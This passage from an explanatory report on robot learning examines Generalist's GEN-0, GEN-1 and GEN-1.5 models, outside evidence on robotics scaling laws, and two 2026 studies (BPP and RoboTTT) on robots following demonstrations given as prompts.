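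The two measures also gave conflicting results on real data. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different partners, collected in ways that ranged from assigning people specific tasks to letting them do anything. On practical applications, the dataset that produced the highest prediction error also produced the lowest reverse KL. Generalist says a model with this combination tends to keep several ways of doing a task, which can help if it later improves by trial and error. Models with low values on both measures tend to be better suited to ordinary fine-tuning. The company also concluded that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, which complicates any scaling law based only on the amount of data.

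*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) is the most direct outside test of prediction error. It compared held-out error with success in 930 trials in which a small robot arm had to put a ball in a basket. The trials used four types of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and for every type, more demonstrations reduced the error and raised the success rate. This supports Generalist's approach when only the amount of data changes, but the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

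Comparisons between models were much less reliable. At 200 demonstrations, two models with almost equal errors succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. Most of the gap came from trials in which the first model never moved the arm. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. When Cowling looked only at trials in which that model started moving, lower error correlated quite closely with higher success.

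This was one short task on one inexpensive arm, so the numbers may not apply to GEN-0. But the problem should be worse on longer tasks. The survey *Physical AI* explains a standard bound for behavior cloning, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. If a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the demonstrators reached, the gap between its performance and theirs over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$. At the same error rate, making a task ten times as long raises the bound a hundredfold. So success rates may not improve smoothly even when prediction error does.

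### Outside evidence on scaling

Researchers had reported scaling laws in robotics before GEN-0, so Generalist's later claim that GEN-0 showed "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics" is too strong. Cowling describes earlier research in which a policy's ability to handle new places and objects followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects it had trained on. *RoboJEPA* (2026) mentions a 2024 scaling law for a robotic world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Generalist's contribution with GEN-0 was to report such a law for a general robot policy at a much larger scale.

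Other groups have since found that robots succeed at tasks more often when pretrained on more data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that, on one of the two robots tested, success rose from 17.1% of attempts with 300 hours of training data to 22.6% with 1,200 hours, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. The comparison did not hold computing power equal, so data may not explain all of the gain. The models also failed all 240 trials of working a zipper, regardless of data size. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) likewise reports rising success on 25 tasks as real-robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

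Results from recordings of people, which are closer to Generalist's data, are more mixed. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), success on a benchmark rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of first-person video to 80.0% with 10,000 hours, or about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A model trained without any of the video reached 69.5%. In another comparison, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% from 100 to 50,000 hours on the benchmark's standard scenes, which were easy enough that extra data had little left to improve.

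Adding hours may also achieve nothing if the recordings are incompatible. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) found no scaling when combining data from different sources in a naive format, and found improvement only after giving the recordings a common representation. Generalist's matched grippers may avoid some of this problem because they give much of its data a similar form from the start.

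Outside researchers have therefore confirmed the general trend, but not Generalist's curve. In October 2026, *RoboJEPA* still described scaling laws in robotics as largely an open question because good interaction data is scarce. Even the 50,000 hours of video in *Open-HumanWAM* are less than a fifth of the hours used to train GEN-0.

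## GEN-1, April 2026: 99% success after one hour of robot data

Generalist announced GEN-1 on April 2, 2026, five months after GEN-0. The company reported that GEN-1 averaged 99% success on tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%, completed two of them nearly three times as fast as earlier systems, and needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist calls this level of performance "mastery", which it defines as a combination of reliability, speed and the ability to improvise when something goes wrong. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributed the figures to the company and added no test of its own.

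### What changed from GEN-0

The pretraining dataset had grown from 270,000 hours to more than half a million. Generalist also used more computing power, though it did not say how much. The extra data alone probably does not explain the improvement. Even if the undisclosed exponent in GEN-0's power law were as high as 0.3, doubling the data would reduce prediction error by only about 19%. Success rates do not track prediction error exactly, but failures fell by far more than that, from 36 in every 100 attempts to one.

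Generalist lists several other changes to how it trains and runs the model. New pretraining methods get more out of the same computing power. After pretraining, the company adds reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through its own attempts, and "multimodal human guidance", which it does not explain. On the robot, GEN-1 uses an updated version of Harmonic Reasoning and new forms of paged attention, a technique from language models for managing the memory that holds recent input. These help the network respond quickly enough to control a moving arm.

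Generalist says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model because so many components contribute to its results. It compares GEN-1 to chatbots, which also depend on a lot of software around the network. The 99% success rate is therefore for the whole system after training on a task, and we can infer little from it about what the pretrained network could do by itself.

### Three tasks, with and without pretraining

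The announcement's best evidence is a comparison on three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding cardboard boxes and packing phones. Generalist tested GEN-1 against the November 2025 version of GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 that learned each task without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
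| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Pretraining raised average success by 45 percentage points, which is the difference between the first two columns. The gain ranged from 20 points on phones to 68 on boxes.

It is harder to say what raised the average from 64% to 99%, because Generalist changed the data, training methods and run-time software together. The announcement doesn't report any test of GEN-1's post-training on the old GEN-0 base or on a network with no pretraining, either of which would have helped to separate these causes.

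The November version of GEN-0 was also no longer the best baseline. Generalist notes that at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, it had shown an improved GEN-0 model doing a task similar to phone packing. Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* describes a robot that packed boxes throughout the exhibition's opening hours, using delicate paper and cardboard parts that had to fit closely together. The robot was a new design with two arms on a mobile base, and it was running the task two days after it reached the company's Boston office. Generalist published no success rate for the demonstration, but the demonstration suggests that some of the progress credited to GEN-1 came from improvements already in use on GEN-0.

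Generalist also gives these percentages without the number of trials. If a robot failed once in 100 attempts, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 94.5% to almost 100%.

### What the long runs add

Generalist also published recordings of GEN-1 working for long periods without human intervention. It packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row, serviced more than 200 robot vacuums, folded more than 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts, and packed more than 100 phones. In another run it sorted auto parts into kits for over an hour. Elite Robots (2026), a manufacturer of robot arms, says the block and box runs used its hardware.

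These runs provide some of the information missing from the percentages. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, the chance of 200 in a row is about 13%, so the box and vacuum runs are consistent with a 99% success rate. The chance of 1,800 in a row is only about one in 70 million, so the robot must have been considerably more reliable than 99% at packing blocks. Setting $p^n = 0.05$ gives a rough lower limit on the success rate, which is 99.8% for the blocks, 98.5% for the boxes and 97% for the phones.

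The company's choice of which recordings to publish can explain little of this result, because a robot with a 95% success rate would complete 200 boxes in a row only about once in 28,500 tries. A more serious caveat is that the robot could have dropped a box and picked it up again, since "without intervention" means only that nobody stepped in.

For most customers, that would still count as success. Andrew Barry told Automated that people also miss when they reach for things but almost always complete the task because they try again. He said GEN-1 sometimes does the same.

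### Faster than the demonstrations

GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's model π0 each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. GEN-1 packed a phone in 15.5 seconds. It was 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0 at both tasks. The box times start when the robot touches the box to fold it and end when the fold is complete, so they exclude the time spent fetching the next box.

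Working this fast takes more than speeding up the motors, because at higher speeds objects keep moving after the gripper lets go, friction behaves differently, camera images blur, and the network has less time to react. Generalist partly attributes GEN-1's speed to the fast movements in its handheld recordings. But GEN-1 can also work faster than the demonstrations of the task itself, which a policy trained only to copy them would not be expected to do.

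Generalist attributes this partly to reinforcement learning. Unlike behavior cloning, reinforcement learning scores the result of an attempt. In its general form, training looks for weights that maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is one complete attempt by the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R(\tau)$ is its score, called the reward. Generalist has not published its reward, but a simple one could give 1 point for a folded box and subtract 0.01 for every second taken. A policy that always succeeds in 34 seconds would then average 0.66. One that takes 12 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time would average 0.87, so training would favor the faster policy. If rushing reduced its success rate to 70%, however, its average would fall to 0.58, and training would favor the slower one.

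The newsletter This Week in Robotic Learning considers box folding the only task on which GEN-1 clearly beat a competitor. On laundry, it rated GEN-1's folding of 86 T-shirts in a row as less impressive than that of Physical Intelligence's model, which had folded a variety of items in an unfamiliar home.

### What "one hour of robot data" covers

An hour is very little data, because the network has to learn both the task and the robot's body, which it never controlled in pretraining. GEN-0's best results took more than 550 hours of task data. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0's performance with a tenth of the task-specific data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps.

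Generalist does not say whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's attempts during reinforcement learning. In an hour, a robot could fold only about 106 boxes at GEN-0's speed, or about 300 at GEN-1's final speed. That would be little practice for learning by trial and error, so the attempts may well be additional.

The phrase "robot data" could also exclude recordings that people made of the same task. Samantha Castellanos, Generalist's founding mechanical engineer, told Mitchell how she later adapted the company's model to new tools, including a screwdriver and a vegetable peeler. For each task, her team first trained the model on 2 to 80 hours of human data, then ran it on a robot and collected another 4 to 80 minutes of data. The tape dispenser worked up to ten times in a row after only four minutes of robot data, in addition to the hours of human data. An unusual tool probably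 requires more data than a standard gripper, so the April tasks may have needed less human data, or none.

Engineers also spend time finding and fixing problems. Castellanos's screwdriver didn't work at first because she hadn't trained the model for long enough. Barry told Automated about robots that had learned to miss an object before picking it up, because the demonstrators had sometimes done so. Behavior cloning trains a model to copy the demonstrator's actions, including mistakes. Another robot couldn't push a hose into a foam pad properly because the original demonstrations left out a necessary movement. Barry spent about two hours demonstrating that movement and trained a new model overnight, and the robot could do the task the next day. This is quick by the standards of industrial programming, but the extra demonstrations alone took about twice as long as the advertised hour.

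### How useful is 99%?

Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds. It also warns that improvised behavior can be a liability. This Week in Robotic Learning asks whether nearly all of the attempted tasks reached 99%, or half, or a fifth. Generalist has not said, so a customer with a new task cannot estimate the chance that GEN-1 will master it.

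Even 99% may be too low for a production line. A robot that packed a phone every 15.5 seconds would handle about 1,860 phones in an eight-hour shift and fail on about 19 of them. At 99.99%, it would fail about once every five shifts. Barry said in his interview that "99% is not 99.99%". He spoke of "glimpses" of commercial viability and compared GEN-1 to GPT-3, which was good enough for summaries and some advertising copy but not for most work. The announcement makes a stronger claim, that GEN-1 unlocks commercial viability "across a broad range of tasks", but Barry's assessment fits the evidence better.

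The public could at least watch Generalist's models at the Automate trade show in June, where the models folded boxes with one manufacturer's arms and repaired robot vacuums with another's, according to Mitchell. A live demonstration is harder to edit than a video, but it doesn't replace an independent count of successes and failures.

### Every task still needed a training run

By the spring of 2026, Generalist no longer had to collect new data for every location. Barry said tasks transferred between its California and Massachusetts offices without additional data, and that turning off the lights during a demonstration made no visible difference. But new tasks still required training. To find out whether GEN-1 could do a customer's job, Generalist brought the task into its own offices, sometimes with the customer's parts, and trained a model on it.

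New tools required training as well. In July, Generalist measured how far fine-tuning for different tools moved GEN-1's weights. If $W_0$ is the pretrained weights and $W_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the weights after fine-tuning, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_0 \rVert}{\lVert W_0 \rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The change ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and a power screwdriver required more than a pair of tongs. Whisks changed the parts of the network that process sensor data much more than peelers did, which Generalist thinks is because their thin wires are hard to see. A model trained on a mixture of tools could adjust when someone swapped its tool in the middle of a task, but it still depended on that earlier training.

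Soon after GEN-1, Generalist published an essay setting out its next goal. The company's long-term aim is a robot that can do unfamiliar tasks with no task-specific data. Until then, Generalist proposed allowing a small amount of robot data for each task and steadily reducing it while improving performance. GEN-1 needed about an hour of data per task, and teaching the robot a different job still meant collecting that data and waiting for a training run to finish.

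## June and July 2026: controlled studies of demonstrations used as prompts

Instead of training a model again, researchers could put a demonstration in its input, as ICRT had done in 2024 for a handful of motions. Two papers from the summer of 2026 examined this approach in much more detail. Patel and colleagues posted theirs in June and last revised it in October. They changed one factor at a time to find out what a policy needs before it can follow a demonstration of a new task. In July, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, published *RoboTTT*, which describes a policy that stores recent experience in weights that keep changing while the robot works.

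Both groups explicitly trained their models to use demonstrations, so neither paper can show whether the ability would emerge without such training. But both papers report the size of their training data and the number of trials, which makes it easier to see what their results depend on.

### How the Behavior Prompting Policy uses a demonstration

Patel and colleagues built the Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) by adding a network that processes demonstrations to an ordinary diffusion policy. Each demonstration consists of camera images and the actions between them. BPP splits the demonstration into chunks and compresses each chunk into one vector of 768 numbers. It does this once, at the start of a run, and keeps the vectors.

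Whenever the robot needs new actions, BPP computes another vector, called the query, from what the robot senses now and compares it with every chunk. This operation is called cross-attention. In its basic form, chunk $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ is a vector computed from chunk $i$, and $m$ is the length of these vectors. The result is $\sum_i w_i v_i$, a weighted average of other vectors $v_i$ that also come from the chunks. Suppose a demonstration has three chunks, and the numbers inside the exponentials are 0, 3 and 0. The middle chunk then gets about 91% of the weight, so nearly all the information comes from that part of the demonstration. An action generator then uses this information to produce movements by diffusion in 16 passes, without going back to the demonstration.

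Like the 2017 block-stacking network, BPP trains by using one demonstration of a task to predict the actions in other recordings of it. The way researchers group recordings into tasks therefore limits what a demonstration can convey. If recordings of people picking up a mug by the handle and by the rim count as one task, the grip in the prompt doesn't indicate which grip BPP has to predict, so training doesn't teach it to copy that grip. Patel and colleagues note that the robot would follow the grip it was shown only if each grip were a separate task.

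BPP is small compared with GEN-0. The network that processes demonstrations has 57 million parameters, and the action generator has 151 million. Each training run took one to two days on four GPUs, so a university lab could repeat the experiments.

### New drawings and new combinations

In DrawAnything, one of the two benchmarks, the robot has to reproduce a line drawing. For the simulated version, a program generated 2,000 drawings by joining up to six lines, curves and ovals, and produced five demonstrations of each. The tests used 50 new drawings that people had demonstrated by hand. The drawing board could be at a different angle than in the demonstration, so repeating the recorded path would not work.

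Patel and colleagues scored each drawing by its Chamfer distance from the target. This is usually the average distance from each point in one drawing to the nearest point in the other, measured in both directions. BPP's error on the new drawings was 3.43 pixels, 80.7% lower than that of a policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing, so that policy's error was about 18 pixels. Both policies used the same action generator, so the difference comes from how they received the task.

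The picture helped little. It shows the whole shape but leaves out the order of the strokes and the pen's position along the way. The policy that used pictures did well on drawings from its training data, so its main problem was generalizing to new ones.

On a real robot with a marker and a whiteboard, the demonstration reduced the error by 47.9%. This test covered only six new drawings, with ten attempts at each. The way error was measured may partly explain the smaller improvement. The other policy often drew near-random strokes over roughly the right area, so its points were fairly close to some part of the target even though the drawing looked nothing like it.

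The real-robot policy was trained on 1,000 drawings. People drew 200 of them using a handheld gripper fitted with an iPhone and a marker, and a scripted robot drew the other 800. The gripper, called iPhUMI, is based on the Universal Manipulation Interface, and its app can send a new demonstration wirelessly to the robot's computer.

The other benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, generates household tasks in a simulator. In one set, the robot must move one of two identical bowls from a particular place to another. In the other, it must do two things in order, such as turning on the stove and then putting the bowl on it. Patel and colleagues kept ten tasks of each kind out of training. On the two-step tasks, a demonstration improved success by up to 20.8% over a language instruction.

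These tasks were new only as combinations. One required the robot to move the bowl from the stove to a ramekin. BPP had trained on nine other tasks that started with the bowl on the stove, and nine that ended with a bowl on the ramekin. Patel and colleagues found no evidence that BPP could learn an entirely new tabletop motion from one demonstration. They also recorded the demonstrations in the same environment where the robot later worked, with the objects in different positions.

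Demonstrations also make little difference when a sentence describes the task well. On the original LIBERO benchmark, where the test tasks are familiar, BPP averaged 97.5% success and the language policy averaged 96.2%.

### More tasks matter more than more demonstrations

The paper's main finding is that, with the total number of demonstrations fixed, training on a few demonstrations each of many drawings gave better results on new drawings than training on many demonstrations each of a few. Performance on new drawings also improved as Patel and colleagues added more training drawings, with just five demonstrations of each.

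A likely reason is that a network can memorize a small set of tasks. If it has trained on only 20 drawings, it can use a demonstration to identify which one to draw, then produce strokes it already learned, but this fails for a drawing outside that set. With 2,000 drawings, memorizing all of them becomes harder than learning to follow the demonstration, and a policy that follows demonstrations can also handle a new drawing.

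The training drawings also had to be complex enough. A policy trained only on drawings with one to three parts adapted poorly to complicated new ones. Training only on drawings with four to six parts gave the best results but needed substantially more demonstrations.

Patel and colleagues then tried the opposite case, with many demonstrations of only three tasks. A two-armed robot had to fold a sweater's left sleeve, fold its right sleeve, or fold the bottom up. The sweater always started unfolded, so the robot could not infer the task from the scene. They recorded about 150 complete demonstrations of each task and about 1,000 corrections across all three. The tests used new demonstrations of the same three tasks.

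| Task | Successes with language, out of 25 | Successes with a demonstration, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold left sleeve | 24 | 19 |
| Fold right sleeve | 25 | 25 |
| Fold bottom up | 25 | 15 |

In 12 of the 16 failures with a demonstration, the robot did all or part of a different task. Sometimes its right arm correctly grabbed the bottom of the sweater while its left arm folded the sleeve. The written instruction is easier to use here because it is a short, direct label for the task. Demonstrations vary in length and in the position of the sweater, so the model may learn to associate a task with something irrelevant, such as a background that appeared more often in that task's recordings.

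The laundry policy had 30 times as many complete demonstrations per task as the simulated drawing policy, yet its prompts controlled it less reliably. This fits the finding about variety, but folding cloth also differs from drawing in many other ways, and the results come from a single trained model. The drawing experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the number of tasks directly. For a robot that does a few fixed jobs, the laundry result suggests that typed instructions will work better than demonstrations as prompts.

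### What the prompt has to contain

The weights $w_i$ also show which parts of a demonstration BPP uses during a run. Patel and colleagues analyzed them and found that the policy follows the demonstration step by step, using it as a series of closely spaced subgoals. The 2017 block-stacking network similarly matched its current stage to a moment in the demonstration. Following the demonstration step by step is less flexible than inferring the final goal and finding a new way to reach it, but it explains how BPP can copy a particular way of doing a task.

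It also fits what happened when Patel and colleagues removed parts of the prompt. BPP needed the images to find its place in the demonstration. Removing the actions made its drawings less accurate, because the prompt includes only some of the images and the actions describe what happened between them. With less than one image per second, BPP had trouble following new drawings. Removing the recorded cursor position did no harm, but only because the cursor was already visible in the images.

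A robot needs little information about force to draw, but force matters more when it wipes a surface or pushes in a plug. The later paper *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) therefore adds a record of contact forces over time to the demonstration.

People also hesitate and wobble when they demonstrate something. Slowing the simulated demonstrations by a quarter raised BPP's error by about 6%, random wobbles raised it by about 7%, and three one-second pauses raised it by 24%. A pause adds several nearly identical moments to the demonstration, which probably makes it harder to tell which one matches the current drawing.

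BPP had more trouble when something changed during the run. In one test, the experimenters erased the last three seconds of drawing. Ideally, the policy would return to the corresponding part of the demonstration and redraw the missing lines, but BPP's error rose from 3.35 to 8.83 pixels. The error of a modified version of ICRT rose more, from 5.07 to 15.54 pixels. ICRT keeps the whole run in its context, so it still had images of the erased lines.

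Without the erasure, most of BPP's advantage over ICRT came from how it generates actions. When Patel and colleagues replaced BPP's diffusion with the simpler prediction method ICRT uses, its error rose to 4.84 pixels, close to ICRT's 5.07. How the models processed the demonstration therefore made little difference to accuracy on this benchmark.

### RoboTTT: storing a demonstration in fast weights

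BPP keeps a vector for every chunk, so a longer demonstration takes more memory. RoboTTT compresses everything into a fixed number of weights. Jiang and colleagues built it on GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia robot foundation model that normally chooses actions using only what the robot senses at that moment. They added a small network to each of the 16 layers in the part that generates actions. The weights of these networks are called fast weights because they change while the robot works, whereas the model's other weights stay fixed after training.

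The technique is called test-time training. At time $t$, the model computes three vectors, $K_t$, $V_t$ and $Q_t$, from its current input. It then updates the fast weights $W$ and uses them to produce an output $O_t$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W\lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t)-V_t\rVert^2,\qquad O_t=f_{W_t}(Q_t)$$

Here $f_W$ is the small network, and $\eta$ is its learning rate. The first equation is a gradient step that brings the network's output for $K_t$ closer to $V_t$. The second passes $Q_t$ to the updated network to retrieve information. Since $V_t$ comes from the input, nobody has to supply a correct answer while the robot is working.

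As an example, let $f_W(K)=WK$, where $W$ is a single number that starts at 0. If $K=1$, $V=2$ and $\eta=0.25$, the gradient is −4, so one step changes $W$ from 0 to 1. Repeating the same input changes $W$ to 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. If $V$ changes, further steps gradually overwrite the old value. A larger network can store different values for different $K$, so new information doesn't have to erase everything else. RoboTTT uses a two-layer network, and performance was 27% worse when Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer.

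The fast weights take up the same amount of memory after five minutes as after five seconds, and choosing an action takes no longer. But a fixed amount of memory cannot retain every detail. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) tries to use the space better by training the fast weights to keep only information that the policy cannot recover from the current observation or a separate memory.

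RoboTTT is a borderline case of in-context learning, because some of its weights, called fast weights, change during a run. Jiang and colleagues still use the term, which seems reasonable because the fast weights serve as temporary memory and return to the same starting values, $W_0$, for each new run. *Entangle* (2026) describes a later system that follows human videos and keeps all its weights fixed while the robot works.

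### Training the memory

Fast weights with arbitrary starting values would store information in a form that the rest of the policy couldn't use. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran the updates during training too, over long sequences of recorded activity, and measured how well the policy predicted the actions along the way. Training adjusted $W_0$ and the calculations that produce $K_t$, $V_t$ and $Q_t$ to improve those predictions. As in the 2017 meta-learning method, this required computing gradients of gradients. Jiang and colleagues also cite *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), which applied this idea to a language model that continues to learn while it processes text.

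Calculating the gradient over a long sequence takes a lot of memory because it requires storing intermediate results from every step. Jiang and colleagues divided each sequence into segments and calculated gradients only within them. The fast weights still carried over from one segment to the next, so they could retain information from the entire sequence.

The action generator needed a change as well. It trains by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. Training mixes a recorded action $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get

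$$A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

and the network has to predict $A-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. When $\tau$ is near 1, there is little noise left and the task is easy. Using the same $\tau$ for a whole sequence made the sequence uniformly easy or uniformly hard, and training became unstable. Jiang and colleagues instead drew a different $\tau$ for each chunk of actions. Without this change, the robot moved so inaccurately that it made no meaningful progress.

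### Copying a circuit from one human video

The one-shot test involved assembling two or three parts, such as lamps, motors and switches, on a circuit board. The parts and their order of assembly varied, giving about 80 possible configurations. Jiang and colleagues trained on 20 of them and kept the other 60 for testing.

For each training configuration, they recorded 5 to 20 videos of a person assembling it by hand while the robot stayed still. They then joined each video to a recording of the robot building the same configuration. The video part changed the fast weights, but the action loss covered only the robot part. Fu and colleagues had likewise left the prompt out of the loss. The typed instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build.

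After one video of an unseen configuration, RoboTTT assembled the circuit correctly in 6 out of 10 attempts. A version with Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a simpler kind of memory that also has a fixed size, failed all 10, picking up the wrong parts or assembling them in the wrong order. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. But with so few attempts, RoboTTT's true success rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%.

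This test is harder than BPP's in one respect, because the video shows bare human hands and contains no recorded robot actions. But the robot already had six hours of training data on assembling these circuits. An unseen configuration was a new selection or order of familiar parts, so the robot needed the video to learn which circuit to build, but not how to attach a lamp.

Typed instructions could convey the same information. When the instruction described the configuration, RoboTTT completed 13 of 20 unseen circuits. Jiang and colleagues report that its average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished circuits, was 78% with an instruction and 65% with a video. The video therefore did not improve on language here, although it would be more useful for an assembly that is hard to describe.

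### Using the robot's own mistakes as context

Leaving part of a recording out of the loss also allowed Jiang and colleagues to train on failures. The robot assembled a toy car, and a person took over whenever it made a mistake. The researchers let the mistakes update the fast weights but computed the loss only on the person's corrections, so that the model could learn which correction follows which mistake.

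This raised RoboTTT's score on the toy car by 36%. Training on the corrections alone improved the two models with memory, RoboTTT and GDN, by an average of 13%. In one run, the robot missed a screw with its drill, lifted its arm, missed again, and succeeded on the third attempt.

The experimenters also removed a part that the robot had already installed. RoboTTT put it back in 33 of 40 trials, GDN in 31, and the original GR00T N1.7 in 21. All three models had trained on examples of such interruptions. A simple memory like GDN's can therefore be enough to recover from a missing part, even though it failed completely at copying circuits from a video.

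### Does a longer context help?

Jiang and colleagues pretrained versions of RoboTTT with contexts ranging from 128 to about 8,000 timesteps, then trained and tested each on three assembly tasks. The average score rose steadily with context length and had not leveled off at 8,000 timesteps. It was 43.9% with 1,000 timesteps, or about half a minute, and 71.5% with 8,000, or over four minutes. The best version of GR00T N1.7, which also received one earlier frame, scored 45.6%, so RoboTTT needed considerably more than half a minute of context to gain a clear advantage.

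One reason for the improvement is that the tasks are long. The shortest takes about a minute, so a model pretrained on half-minute sequences has to keep updating its fast weights for much longer than it did in pretraining. The final training on each task used sequences of only 1,000 timesteps for every version, so the benefit of pretraining on longer sequences persisted after training on short ones.

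Part of the gain may come from extra data, since the 8,000-timestep version could process up to twice as many recorded moments per training step as the 1,000-timestep version. Extra data is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because GDN was trained with the same range of context lengths and did not improve steadily.

More history can also make a policy worse. On the toy car, giving GR00T N1.7 one earlier frame reduced its score from 57% to 39.5%. Jiang and colleagues think the extra frame can introduce misleading correlations. For example, a policy trained on smooth demonstrations might learn to continue its current movement, even when that movement is wrong.

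In the main tests, RoboTTT averaged 79%, compared with 42% for the original GR00T N1.7 and 56% for GDN. These scores count partial progress, and the toy car tests also included training on corrections. Jiang and colleagues report a score of 89% on the toy car, but the robot finished the whole task in only 9 of 20 attempts. On the longest task, a ten-stage assembly that takes about five minutes, it finished 2 of 10 attempts, and no other model finished any.

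The scaling result is about how well the robot remembers its own work during a long task. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the human-video test at different context lengths, so it is unclear how much a longer context helps a robot learn from one demonstration. A longer context also creates the new problem of tracking both what the demonstrator did and how much of the task the robot has completed. *RoboDemo* (2026), a later system that also uses test-time training, addresses how to reconcile the two.

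## GEN-1.5, August 2026: how a demonstration becomes a prompt

BPP and RoboTTT could follow demonstrations because researchers had trained them to. GEN-1.5 also takes a demonstration as input, but Generalist says it never trained the model to use one. The company did not change the architecture to encourage in-context learning, add the inner and outer loops of meta-learning, or arrange recordings so that one served as an example for the next.

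### Inputs and outputs

GEN-1.5 takes in video, typed language, proprioception and readings from other sensors that Generalist does not name. Its context window covers 30 seconds. It outputs actions at 100 Hz, so the window spans 3,000 action steps. ICRT, from Fu and colleagues, ran at only about 15 Hz. A hand moving at one meter per second travels 1 cm between steps at 100 Hz but almost 7 cm at 15 Hz, so GEN-1.5 can specify fast movements in much finer detail.

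Like many recent policies, GEN-1.5 may generate actions in chunks, so it may not process new camera images 100 times a second. Because Generalist gives neither the chunk length nor the cameras' frame rate, it is unclear how quickly the model can react when a marker starts to slip.

### Eight months of pretraining

When Generalist announced GEN-1.5 in August 2026, the model had been pretraining continuously for more than eight months. The run must have started by mid-December 2025, soon after the GEN-0 announcement and well before GEN-1's. Generalist says the run began in parallel with the work on GEN-1, so GEN-1.5 appears to be a separate model rather than GEN-1 with extra training.

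The company let the run continue because every metric it tracked kept improving. During the run, it made what it calls "surgical" changes to the architecture and algorithms, which produced sudden gains. Changing a network partway through training is delicate because new parts have to work with weights that adapted to the old design, but starting over would throw away months of computation.

Generalist's plot shows next-action prediction error on held-out data falling through three phases of training. The company does not explain what separates the phases, though the design changes are an obvious candidate. Because the design also changed during the run, outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed, so the plot is weaker evidence about the effect of data than GEN-0's scaling experiments were.

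### What Generalist has not disclosed

Generalist has published less about GEN-1.5 than about either of its predecessors.

| | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | GEN-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1, 6 and 7 billion | Not given | Not given |
| Hours of pretraining data | 270,000 | More than 500,000 | Not given |
| Robot recordings in pretraining | None, according to the GEN-1 announcement | None | Not stated |
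| Outside access | None announced | Early partners | None announced |

Generalist does not say how much data it used for pretraining. The nearest it comes is reporting that it searched 1,891,392 scenes for pretraining recordings similar to one of its tests, but it does not say how long a scene lasts or whether the search covered the whole dataset. It says little about the architecture beyond calling GEN-1.5 "a large multimodal model". It has not released the weights, a technical paper or an API, which would let outside developers send requests to the model. At the start of November 2026, the August announcement was still the newest post on Generalist's blog.

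Whether pretraining included robot recordings is the missing detail that matters most for judging the one-shot results. Generalist ruled them out for GEN-0 and GEN-1 in April, but for GEN-1.5 it rules out simulation data and does not mention robot data. A model pretrained without robot recordings has to adjust to an unfamiliar body while it works out the task from the prompt, whereas one pretrained with them may need the demonstration only to show what to do.

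### One run, from recording to action

Suppose again that someone wants the robot to put a marker into a cup. The person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, while the equipment records the sensor data and the path of the grippers. The recording lasts 3 to 12 seconds.

A recording of the robot itself doing the task can also serve as a prompt. This comes closest to Paxton's ideal of a demonstration on the same hardware, but the robot must already have done the task, for example under the control of a fine-tuned model or a person. Generalist does not report how many of its test prompts came from people and how many from robots.

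Next, an operator picks the clip in a drag-and-drop interface. In one live recording, the operator prompts the robot to unzip a pencil pouch and then, with a second prompt, to take money out of it. Pauses in a demonstration made BPP less accurate. GEN-1.5 may also be sensitive to them, so the choice of clip could matter, but Generalist has not published a test of this.

The software then inserts the clip into the context window. Generalist does not state the rate at which actions are recorded. If it matches the model's 100 Hz output, a 12-second prompt holds 1,200 action steps and a 3-second prompt holds 300. The rest of the window is for live observations.

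With a 12-second prompt, this live part holds 18 seconds. Once it is full, each new observation replaces the oldest one, while the demonstration stays. Twenty-five seconds into an attempt, the model therefore has no record of the first seven seconds. That hardly matters when the task is putting a marker in a cup, because the camera shows whether the marker is in the cup. It would matter if the robot had to shake a bottle exactly five times, because nothing in the scene shows how many shakes it has done.

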